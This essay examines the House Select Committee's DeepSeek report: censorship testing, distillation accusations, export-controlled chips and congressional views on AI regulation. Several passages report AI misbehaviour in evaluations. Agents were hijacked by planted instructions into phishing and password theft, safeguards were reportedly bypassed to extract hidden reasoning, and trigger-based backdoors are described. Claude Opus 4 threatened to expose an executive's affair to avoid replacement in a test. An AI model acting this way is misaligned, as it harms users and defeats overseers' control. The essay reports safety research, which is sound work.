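The figures for the two versions of R1 come from Remler, and those for V3.1 from Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Ticong puts the American models at 2–3%, and Remler puts them at 1.4% to 3.6%. Overall, the testers found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading CCP narratives as the American ones. That is a real difference, but DeepSeek's rate can still be fairly low because the American rate is so small.

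The original R1, which the committee was writing about in April, repeated fewer talking points in English than the American models did. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's claim that the model's answers "actively erase dissent", at least for an American who ran R1 at home and asked ordinary questions in English. A low score doesn't rule out censorship, though, because a model could also get one by refusing to answer. The result also doesn't refute Webster, whose prompts were far more provocative.

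The committee's warning fits the May version, R1-0528, better. China Media Project (2025) also reported, from separate tests, that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released up to then. It often answered sensitive questions in the language of Chinese state media. Remler concludes that Chinese models become more aligned with the CCP with each new release, but in CAISI's tests V3.1 scored much lower than R1-0528 in both languages, although it came out later.

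Some of the pro-Beijing slant in Chinese may come from the text that models learn from rather than from deliberate training. In *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This can't be the whole explanation, since the American models still scored far below DeepSeek's in CAISI's test.

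For people who run DeepSeek themselves, CAISI's security results may matter more. AI agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. Remler reports that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found R1 was up to 50% more likely to write dangerously insecure code when a prompt mentioned a subject sensitive to the CCP. That pattern could be an accidental side effect of the model's training. Even so, these weaknesses support the committee's statement that DeepSeek "creates security vulnerabilities for its users" better than the encryption flaws do, and keeping data away from China does not remove them.

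It is less clear whether developers can train the censorship out. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a new model that researchers derived from it acknowledged them. But in tests for *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the CCP's influence. An American company that adapts a Chinese model would be wise to test the result for remaining censorship.

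In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, repeated about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its list of questions, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from September. R1-0528 was still the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

The government's next evaluation of a DeepSeek model, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* from May 2026, covers only capability and cost, not censorship. The testers judged V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model they had evaluated, about eight months behind the American frontier. A year earlier, the Select Committee had opened its report with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the American lead was "closer to three months".

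## Did DeepSeek copy American models and use banned chips, as the House report says?

The committee believed DeepSeek had come within months of the American frontier by copying American models and using American chips, many of which Washington was trying to keep out of China. Both charges have some basis. DeepSeek's employees probably did use OpenAI's models in ways that OpenAI forbids, although nobody outside the company knows how much R1 owes to this. If the estimate the committee relied on is right, DeepSeek could have bought five-sixths of the chips legally.

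### How distillation works

Distillation means training a weaker AI model (the student) to imitate a stronger one (the teacher). A developer puts many questions to the teacher and trains the student on the answers. The practice is common and often innocent. Toner (2026), who by then was running Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google distils its large Gemini models to make the cheaper Flash versions. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and few people object.

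Distillation can improve a model with surprisingly few answers. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model on about 1,000 worked answers from a larger one, and its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 39.8% to 53.4%. But as Toner pointed out, nobody can steal a whole model this way. The original model's weights stay with its owner, and the developer using its answers still has to do the rest of the training. Distillation mostly provides good training data, which is otherwise slow and expensive to produce.

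### What OpenAI told the committee

The committee concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to create "an imitation AI model". Its evidence was meetings with American industry leaders, who had "high confidence" that this had happened, and a letter from OpenAI, which it quoted but did not publish. OpenAI is the only one of these companies it named. All of them presumably compete with DeepSeek, but they are also best able to see what DeepSeek did on their services.

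OpenAI claimed in the letter that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning, which its o-series models do not normally show in full. It also claimed that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of its own models, and that DeepSeek employees had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data.

The claim about extracting reasoning is the most serious, and OpenAI could check it against its own records. But in the quoted passage, OpenAI wrote only that such outputs "can be used" for distillation, not that DeepSeek had trained R1 on them. The resemblance between the models is offered as evidence that it did, but this evidence is weaker because the web contains a lot of ChatGPT's text, and any model trained on it may come to resemble ChatGPT in some ways. Grading answers is not distillation in the usual sense,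 although OpenAI's terms probably forbid that too when the grades help a competitor build its model.

The committee was less careful in the sentences after its "highly likely", where it stated as fact that DeepSeek personnel had "infiltrated" American models and fraudulently used dozens of accounts. OpenAI described something closer to customers breaking the rules of its service than to the break-in that "infiltrated" may suggest.

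### Unlawful, unauthorized or a breach of terms

The committee called the distillation "unlawful" in its summary, but "potential unauthorized distillation" in the heading of the relevant chapter. In the text under that heading, it accused DeepSeek of violating American companies' terms of service. The committee did not explain why it used different descriptions, which have different legal consequences.

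OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. If DeepSeek did so, it committed what Toner calls "a contractual violation". OpenAI could close DeepSeek's accounts and sue for damages, assuming it could bring a Chinese company before a court and collect the money. Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime, and the US government would have no case of its own.

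"Unauthorized" means only that OpenAI had not given permission, which matters legally if some law required DeepSeek to have it. Copyright law is the obvious one to consider, but OpenAI would struggle to claim copyright in answers that a model wrote, because American copyright protects the work of human authors.

The committee did not show that the distillation was unlawful, because it named no law that DeepSeek broke. The best candidate is trade secret law. Toner thought that distillation "could potentially" count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, to the extent that it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. She also described a much clearer case, that of Linwei Ding, who took large amounts of confidential information from Google while he worked there. His conviction in January 2026 was the first under the Economic Espionage Act to involve AI. As far as anyone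 has shown, DeepSeek's employees put questions to a model that was open to customers. If they lied to get access, fraud might be easier to prove than trade secret theft.

The Trump administration later distinguished between distillation that amounts to theft and distillation that does not, which the committee had not done. In July 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the government would consider sanctions when covert distillation by Chinese firms crossed "the line into IP theft", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He also mentioned the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. The government can use either measure without first proving theft in court, so whether distillation is legally theft may matter less to DeepSeek than it would to an American company.

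CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* pointed out that OpenAI and other American developers face lawsuits accusing them of training their own models on other people's intellectual property. This is embarrassing for OpenAI given its complaint about DeepSeek, but it doesn't affect whether DeepSeek broke a contract.

### DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1

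DeepSeek's researchers published their fullest account of the training in Nature in September 2025, five months after the House report. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how they started with an earlier DeepSeek model, V3-Base, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct final answers and letting its reasoning develop by trial and error. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

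The resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the researchers went back to V3-Base and trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational style, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on further examples.

If this account is right, OpenAI's output could have entered R1 through the text used to train V3-Base or through the later examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, discusses the first possibility in an appendix. It says that the researchers trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books. According to the appendix, some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly, but the researchers did not include such answers on purpose.

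DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper and works at the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but other laboratories' results with DeepSeek's method suggested to him that it works well enough without OpenAI's examples.

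That is good evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy OpenAI's reasoning, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek didn't copy it. DeepSeek has not published its training data. Its denial is narrower than OpenAI's accusation because it doesn't cover using OpenAI's models to grade answers or filter data, so both companies could be telling the truth about most of this.

### Looking for traces of o1 in R1

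Rawat and colleagues tried to settle such questions by examining the models. For each possible teacher, they measured how much better a model predicts the teacher's answers than an older related model does. If the improvement is greatest for one teacher, that teacher's answers may have been in the model's training data. Using this test, they correctly identified R1 as the teacher for all seven public models they checked that had learned from its answers.

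The researchers then applied the first test to R1 itself, and OpenAI's o1 ranked near the top of the list of possible teachers. QwQ-32B-Preview, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did too, so the result does not clearly point to an American teacher. A second test looked for o1's tendency to use unusual characters, and R1 showed signs of it. The signal was oddly strong, more than ten times as strong as in models the researchers had deliberately trained on o1's answers. The old DeepSeek model they used for comparison may partly explain this.

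The researchers say these results are preliminary and cannot support definitive conclusions. One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research. But their main test works poorly when a teacher model hides its reasoning, as o1 does, so it would tend to miss copying from o1 rather than falsely detect it. Other people can also check this research, unlike the committee's evidence. The results make OpenAI's account somewhat more likely, but they don't show how much R1 gained from any copying.

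### The accusations of 2026

American laboratories said much more about distillation in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google made similar accusations against Chinese firms.

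DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's total. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* lists more than 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. A developer can do something useful with 150,000 answers, given what 1,000 did for a small model, but improving a model that is already near the frontier is much harder. These exchanges were also with Claude, so they are weak evidence of whether R1 learned from OpenAI.

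The US government followed in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China-based groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies dated the campaigns to late 2024, shortly before DeepSeek released R1, and listed the American models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. China rejected the accusations the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

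### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The three agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. Toner had told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers could follow American ones so closely. She thought several other factors, some of them legitimate, mattered at least as much, and that Chinese researchers were "genuinely innovative".

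The disagreement continued in November, when Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) found, from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. An unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

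The agencies may have classified evidence for their stronger claim. But the evidence made public so far, such as counts of accounts and exchanges, shows how hard Chinese companies tried, not how much they gained. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, and no Chinese company has published such a comparison. In DeepSeek's case, other laboratories' success with its training method makes it more believable that those answers were one factor among several.

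Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now also build products on Chinese open models. Unlike the copying that the House report alleges, this isn't necessarily an offence, because the owners of those models published them for others to use.

The agencies' version could weaken the case against slowing American AI. Reuters noted that distillation could undercut chip controls, since it lets Chinese developers draw on their American rivals' abilities. But if American laboratories paused, a company that mainly copies them would soon run out of better models to learn from, and would be less likely to pull ahead than a rival that invents its own methods.

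### Sixty thousand chips

Finally, the committee found that DeepSeek appears to rely on Nvidia chips, including "tens of thousands" that are "currently restricted" from export to China. The committee took its numbers from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consulting firm, which estimated that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips of four types.

Most of the dates below come from *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), which Gregory Allen of CSIS gave as testimony to the House science committee eight days before the report appeared. The H20 date comes from Huot-Marchand.

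| Chip | Estimated number | When the US restricted sales to China | Could DeepSeek have bought it legally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | October 2022 | Yes, before that date |
| H800 | 10,000 | October 2023 | Yes, before that date |
| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 | Yes, before that date |
| H100 | 10,000 | October 2022, before it reached the market | No |

So DeepSeek could have bought up to 50,000 of the 60,000 chips legally. The A100s are the easiest to account for, because DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 of them by mid-2022. Nvidia made the H800 for China, slowing the connections between chips to stay within the limits of the October 2022 rules. Allen reports that officials had realised by December 2022 that such chips defeated the purpose of the rules, but the government did not stop the sales until October 2023.

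The phrase "currently restricted" can cover chips that were legal to export when DeepSeek bought them. On the day of the report, at least 30,000 of the 60,000 chips were restricted (the A100s, H800s and H100s), and DeepSeek could have bought 20,000 of those before the restrictions began. Arguably all 60,000 were restricted, because the Trump administration had told Nvidia only the day before that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The committee doesn't seem to have counted the H20, though, since it recommended extending export controls to that chip.

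No Chinese company could legally buy the 10,000 H100s, even through a subsidiary abroad. If DeepSeek has them, somebody broke American law. But SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, and the committee offered no other evidence for the number.

DeepSeek says it trained its models on H800s. Its final training run for V3 took 2,788,000 chip-hours, which 10,000 H800s could in principle complete in under 12 days. For R1 it used a cluster of 512 H800s, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. In the same September 2025 disclosure, the company acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, which it said it had used for early experiments. So it had enough legal chips for the runs it described, though these figures leave out the hundreds of experiments before V3.

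Allen notes that DeepSeek would have good reason to lie, since admitting that it used H100s would mean confessing to a crime under American law. He also relays a good argument that it told the truth, at least in part. Many of DeepSeek's technical improvements help most when the connections between chips are slow, which is the H800's main weakness, and engineers with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to develop them. Allen concludes that DeepSeek has many H800s and that they were enough to train a model like V3, but he doesn't conclude that it used only H800s. Some Chinese news outlets have reported that it trained R1 on H100s.

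### What the Singapore evidence shows

The committee suspected that banned chips reached China through Singapore. In January 2022, China accounted for a quarter of Nvidia's sales and Singapore for less than 5%. After the export controls began, those shares roughly reversed. But shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue, so most of the chips that customers there paid for went elsewhere.

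The committee said only that this "raises questions", which is fair. Smuggling would produce such a gap, but so would ordinary business, since an international company can pay from its Singapore office for chips it installs in another country. The figures are also too coarse to show anything about DeepSeek. At roughly $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million, which would hardly show up in Nvidia's revenue of about $130 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

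The committee was less fair about the arrests in Singapore. It wrote that the authorities had charged three people "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek". According to the headline of the news report it cited, the charge was fraud, and the link to Nvidia chips came from the media. In another article the committee cited, a Singaporean minister said that the servers in the case "may contain" Nvidia chips. The link to DeepSeek appears in the headline of a third article, from a technology news site that covered the police raids. The committee could still turn out to be right, but in April 2025 nobody had charged the three with supplying DeepSeek or with breaking American export law.

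The evidence of smuggling in general is better. Allen cites a mid-2024 investigation by the news site The Information, whose reporters interviewed members of eight networks that smuggled H100s to China. Each network gave evidence that it had completed deals worth more than $100 million. At that scale, 10,000 smuggled H100s at one company would not be surprising, though none of this shows that DeepSeek was a customer.

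In its reply to the committee, which Huot-Marchand quotes, Nvidia said that "we follow the government's directions to the letter" and listed its contributions to American jobs, taxes and trade. It did not say whether DeepSeek had H100s. Nvidia's statement could be true even if DeepSeek does have them, because smugglers can buy chips from Nvidia's customers or from those customers' customers.

### Did DeepSeek show that export controls don't work?

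When R1 came out, many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed and that nobody needed huge numbers of advanced chips any more. Allen found some merit in the first conclusion but none in the second.

Allen thought it would be a great mistake to attribute DeepSeek's success to theft and propaganda. Western researchers had reproduced some of its results, and American companies were already adapting its techniques. Some of these techniques were new, while others had already been discovered by American companies and kept secret. He judged DeepSeek's models of January 2025 comparable to the best American ones of the previous summer. That puts the gap at about six months, twice as long as the unnamed executive's estimate at the front of the House report.

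He also did not think that DeepSeek had built a frontier model for under $6 million, as many people believed. That figure covers only the final training run of V3, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. It leaves out the earlier experiments, the later stages of training and the cost of running the model for users. SemiAnalysis put High-Flyer and DeepSeek's total spending on servers at $1.63 billion. The price of a given level of performance had also been falling before DeepSeek. Allen cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms alone make AI training about three times as efficient every year. Companies tend to spend such savings on building better models, so a developer with more chips can still expect to build a better one.

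Allen thought DeepSeek did so well partly because the October 2022 controls were badly designed and for a year let China buy chips nearly as useful as the banned ones. He expected the stricter rules of October 2023 to take time to have an effect. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for supporters of export controls, who can blame any Chinese success on the previous version of the rules. Allen did, however, say that the controls would fail if smuggling continued on a large scale, or if the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC learned to make competitive AI chips in large numbers, and he thought both would be very hard to prevent. He wrote that even at their best, controls could only "slow and disrupt" China's efforts.

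Later evidence fits this modest claim reasonably well. DeepSeek had still not caught up in May 2026, when government testers reported an eight-month gap for V4 Pro. That gap is, if anything, wider than the six months or so that Allen's comparison implies for January 2025, though the two estimates use different methods. Heavy American spending could also have kept the gap open without any controls.

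## What did the House Select Committee want done, and did it oppose rules on American AI?

After investigating DeepSeek, the House Select Committee proposed many new rules, several of which would restrict where American companies can sell chips and who can use the chips over the internet. The committee's report on DeepSeek does not argue against a pause, licensing or safety testing. Some members worried that rules would slow American developers, while others wanted stricter rules than Congress has passed.

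### Chips and capital in 2023

In April 2023 Gallagher took members of the committee to California, where they met film and technology executives, including Tim Cook of Apple. In July the committee began investigating American venture capital firms that had backed Chinese companies working on AI, quantum technology and semiconductors. At the committee's hearing on 26 July, Krishnamoorthi explained the concern that such investors bring technical know-how as well as money. He said that 37% of the funding Chinese AI companies raised between 2015 and 2022 came from deals with at least one American investor.

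The 37% figure counts the full value of a deal even if the American share was small, so it doesn't show how much of the money Americans supplied. In Krishnamoorthi's other, more troubling example, one of the firms under investigation appeared to have invested in Intellifusion, a Chinese company on the Entity List for using AI to watch Uyghurs. Josh Wolfe, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Lux Capital, thought that people who invested in China a decade earlier had probably meant well, but that new investments in companies with military ties were "a massive mistake".

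Two weeks after the hearing, President Biden ordered limits on American investment in the same three technologies. His administration had been preparing the order since well before the inquiry, so the committee deserves little of the credit. Congress put investment limits into law in the defence act of December 2025.

Gallagher also asked whether export controls should cover all of China for some technologies, instead of naming companies one at a time. William Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, had just said that he knew of no Chinese company free of the CCP's ownership or influence. That seems to favour countrywide controls, but he didn't clearly endorse them. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, warned against controls that come too late. She said that if China already has a way around a restriction, the restriction may open gaps in the market for others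 to fill and push Chinese companies to leap ahead to a newer technology.

Soon after the hearing, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi sent the Commerce Department their letter asking for tighter chip controls, and the department tightened them in October. Officials were already considering tighter controls in June, so the letter probably added pressure to a decision they were close to making.

### What members said about regulation in 2023

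Krishnamoorthi said in his opening statement that America could "responsibly regulate AI instead of using it to censor and surveil". He listed regulation among the country's strengths in the competition, alongside research and skilled immigration, but didn't say which rules he had in mind.

Two Republicans asked whether regulation was holding the country back. Darin LaHood of Illinois asked how much of the problem came from the United States "getting in our own way through regulations and politics". Wolfe answered mostly about start-ups and supply chains. When Andy Barr of Kentucky asked whether the government was hindering private investment, Wolfe gave the example of Sarbanes-Oxley, a 2002 law on corporate accounting. Nobody in either exchange identified an AI rule that did any harm, though few AI rules existed in July 2023.

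Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, wanted international guardrails for AI and had written to the State Department about them the month before. Evanina thought it naive to expect the CCP to agree to any American framework, but thought a group of other countries might set standards without China. Gorman, who was more hopeful about weapons, told Moulton that cooperating with the CCP was probably not high on the committee's agenda, but that AI weapons needed ground rules so that the danger "doesn't spiral out of control".

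Gorman also gave an example of Chinese rules slowing Chinese AI. Developers there cannot train on everything they find online, because some of it mentions the CCP. Any assessment of how regulation affects the American lead should include this handicap too, though DeepSeek's success 18 months later suggests it was not large.

The parties divided most clearly over spending. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed out that every Republican on the committee had voted against the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funds chip factories and research, and every Democrat had voted for it. Khanna and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to proposed cuts in research funding. Barr accepted some public money for basic science but feared an industrial policy that would imitate China's central planning. Both sides cited China, as senators did when they argued for different AI policies.

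### The recommendations of April 2025

The DeepSeek report contains the committee's most detailed proposals on AI.

| Subject | What the committee recommended | Would it bind American companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Keep the controls, extend them to chips like the H20, work with Japan and the Netherlands, and give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money | Yes, exporters |
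| Remote access | Control access to data centres, computing clusters and models that rely on American chips | Yes, cloud companies and perhaps AI developers |
| Location checks and customer tracking | Require on-chip location checks for exports to high-risk countries, and consider making companies report who uses their products | Yes, makers of chips and equipment |
| Whistleblower rewards | Protect people who report export violations and pay them part of the penalty | No new duty, but violators would face more risk |
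| Procurement ban | Stop the federal government from buying PRC models or using them on its devices | No, only federal bodies |
| Security of frontier developers | Have an agency write physical and cybersecurity standards against theft and distillation | Unclear |
| Testing of frontier models | Work with companies on shared benchmarks and evaluate models for safety and security | Unclear |
| Artificial general intelligence | Monitor Chinese progress, run war games and prepare contingency plans | No |

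Read literally, the recommendation on remote access covers every model trained on American chips, which includes nearly all the leading American ones. The committee presumably wanted to keep out Chinese users in particular, but it didn't say who would need permission to use what.

The committee also wanted export officials to define AI models by what they can do, such as helping to create weapons, and by how much computation they involve. Altman had preferred a test based on capabilities for deciding which models need a licence. If officials learned to apply such a definition to exports, Congress could also use it in a domestic rule, although the committee did not suggest this.

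The proposals on security and testing come closest to regulating how Americans build AI. The committee shared Matheny's fear of theft but did not propose the licence he had wanted. It named several agencies that could write the security standards but did not say whether developers would have to follow them. It also did not say whether the government should test models before their release, or what should happen if one failed. Neither proposal would much delay a company that already takes security seriously, and careless companies could ignore both unless Congress made them compulsory.

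### Safety and loss of control at the June 2025 hearing

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Media Advisory* (2025) announced the committee's next AI hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*, and described its subject as an "AI arms race". Mahnken, Beall and Clark were the witnesses for the 25 June hearing. Moolenaar asked for an "America first AI policy", which he described as defending American industry, enforcing export controls and keeping American technology out of authoritarian hands. He didn't mention domestic safety rules.

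Other members repeatedly raised the danger of AI that people cannot control. Krishnamoorthi played a scene from *The Matrix* in which humans fight a rogue AI army. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence to be "aligned with human values" and to obey laws that apply to humans. He did not explain who would decide whether a system met this standard or how a developer could prove this. He also praised a bill that the Illinois legislature had just passed to ban therapy chatbots.

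Clark described one of Anthropic's own tests to the committee. Researchers had the company's Claude Opus 4 model act as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if it was replaced. According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP, Clark said that models from every major laboratory did similar things, but only in extreme situations that researchers had set up to provoke such behavior.

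When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about this, Clark told him not to, because AI companies do such research and publish it. Dunn said he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better". His doubt was reasonable, since the companies published this research by choice and could stop. Clark himself wanted to make sure they continued.

Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require third-party checks. Clark thought it was too early for a mandate because government and industry first had to agree on good tests, ideally within a year. But he also expected very powerful AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027. On that schedule, Congress would have had only about six months after getting reliable tests to pass a law using them before it was needed. Clark wanted to wait because of the state of the science, not because of China, although he said the question showed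 how hard it was to weigh safety against speed.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called the AI race "a race for control and governance" as well as speed. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, with consequences for everyone "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order". Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers. Her question is difficult for both sides of the debate, because American safety rules would not prevent a Chinese accident, and neither would an American lead unless the United States used it to influence how China builds AI.

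### Did the committee oppose rules on American AI?

The House Select Committee did not officially oppose rules on American AI. Its DeepSeek report, which the committee's leaders from both parties released together, is the closest it has come to an official position on AI, and the report doesn't mention a pause or licences for American models. This omission is weak evidence that the committee approved of such rules, because the House set it up to study the CCP, not AI safety in general. Still, if the committee had believed that safety rules would give China the lead, the report would have been an obvious place to say so.

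None of the 14 members who spoke in June 2025 mentioned a pause or licensing, but their more general views on regulation followed party lines. The four members who most clearly favoured rules or oversight were all Democrats: Krishnamoorthi, Khanna, Tokuda and Moulton, who supported federal guardrails. The four who seemed most worried about slowing down were Republicans. Dusty Johnson suggested safety conflicts with speed, Dunn said he shared Mahnken's concern about overregulation, and LaHood asked about the state-law moratorium. Nathaniel Moran of Texas said the country could win if government would "just get out of the way and let them innovate".

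Fear of China led even Moran, a critic of government interference, towards regulation. He asked what line the United States must not allow the Chinese to cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors, and that the government needs to be involved in testing by then. Moran said he "absolutely" agreed. His question had been about China, so he may not have meant to endorse testing American systems, but Beall's answer applied to any country's AI. Beall had also just explained that when an American company publishes a powerful open-weight model, Chinese developers can download it and run it on chips they already have. Moran called this the open source problem and wanted to address it. Any solution would limit what American developers may release.

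Johnson, too, said that the country needed to get safety right. He came closest to arguing that the race with China was a reason not to restrain American AI, but he only asked how much emphasis on safety would be too much, and did not name a rule he opposed.

By June 2026, Khanna had become the committee's ranking member, its most senior Democrat, according to Legis1. He had raised the idea of mandatory testing in 2025.

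### Bans on Chinese models and other requests

Some agencies had already stopped their staff from using DeepSeek before the committee recommended a procurement ban. The defence act of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act, which Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar announced at the June hearing, would apply to the whole federal government and also cover Russian models.

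Krishnamoorthi defended the bill by saying that the government should not send its data to China. That is a good reason to ban DeepSeek's app, but not to ban an open-weight model that an agency runs on its own computers. Clark offered a better reason for a wider ban. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a certain word or phrase appears in its input, and then, for example, to write insecure code. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to test one model for such a trigger. Unless a Chinese model is much better or cheaper than the alternatives, an agency would probably do better to buy something else.

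The same defence act required the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys and to set up a steering committee on very advanced AI, including AGI. These measures resemble two of the Select Committee's recommendations, but they cover only the Pentagon and its suppliers. In the Senate, Rounds and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in 2025 to reward people who report chip smuggling.

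### The H20 and the H200

The committee had less success with its request to keep the H20 out of China. Nvidia designed the chip for the Chinese market after the stricter rules of October 2023. It had less computing power but kept a high memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Bandwidth matters most when a trained model is answering questions, so a chip that is poor for training can still be very useful. Torres asked in June whether ignoring memory bandwidth had been a "fatal flaw" in the original controls. Clark did not answer directly, but said the Commerce Department needed more technical staff to design and monitor the rules.

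The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, as the committee had wanted, but in July it said it would grant Nvidia licences to sell it there. Moolenaar wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to object. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

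Dally warned in 2023 that controls would drive customers and programmers to other countries' chips, which is a serious argument for selling chips to China. Moolenaar asked a similar question in June, whether the controls might keep American technology from spreading. Clark replied that the United States has no control over chips once they are in China, whereas data centres elsewhere can follow American security rules. His company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips, but the distinction is sensible.

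Krishnamoorthi also responded to Nvidia's claim that the controls would stunt its growth with a chart showing that the company's revenue had reached new highs after they began. The chart shows that Nvidia could afford the controls, but not how much more it would have earned without them.

### Remote access and location checks

Beall told the committee that Chinese companies were getting around the chip controls by renting restricted chips through cloud services. He recommended the Remote Access Security Act, which would close this loophole. The House passed a version of it in January 2026, but before it became law, the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule and said it would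 help protect "America's lead in the AI race". He was using the race to defend regulation, since the rule limits what American cloud companies can sell.

Moolenaar's Chip Security Act has become more flexible since he introduced it. It originally required location checks. In one method, a server in a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is within a certain distance. If a chip supposed to be in Malaysia never replies quickly to a nearby server, the seller has reason to investigate.

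In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act that makes location checks only one of several options, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Another option is "periodic" inspection of the places where customers keep their chips. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise smugglers can move things before the inspectors arrive. This is a strong objection if Commerce relies on inspections alone. The flexibility could also help, since officials could adopt better methods as they appear, but much depends on whether officials want the checks to detect smuggling.

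### Nvidia and the White House

By late 2026 the committee was in open conflict with Nvidia, and to some extent with an administration led by its chair's own party. On 12 November Moolenaar and the Republican chairs of the House Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees asked Jensen Huang, Tim Teter and Jeffrey Kessler to appear before Congress, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Teter was its general counsel, and Kessler was the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. Republicans also wanted to hear from Lutnick, CBS News reported in *GOP lawmakers push Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to appear before Congress*.

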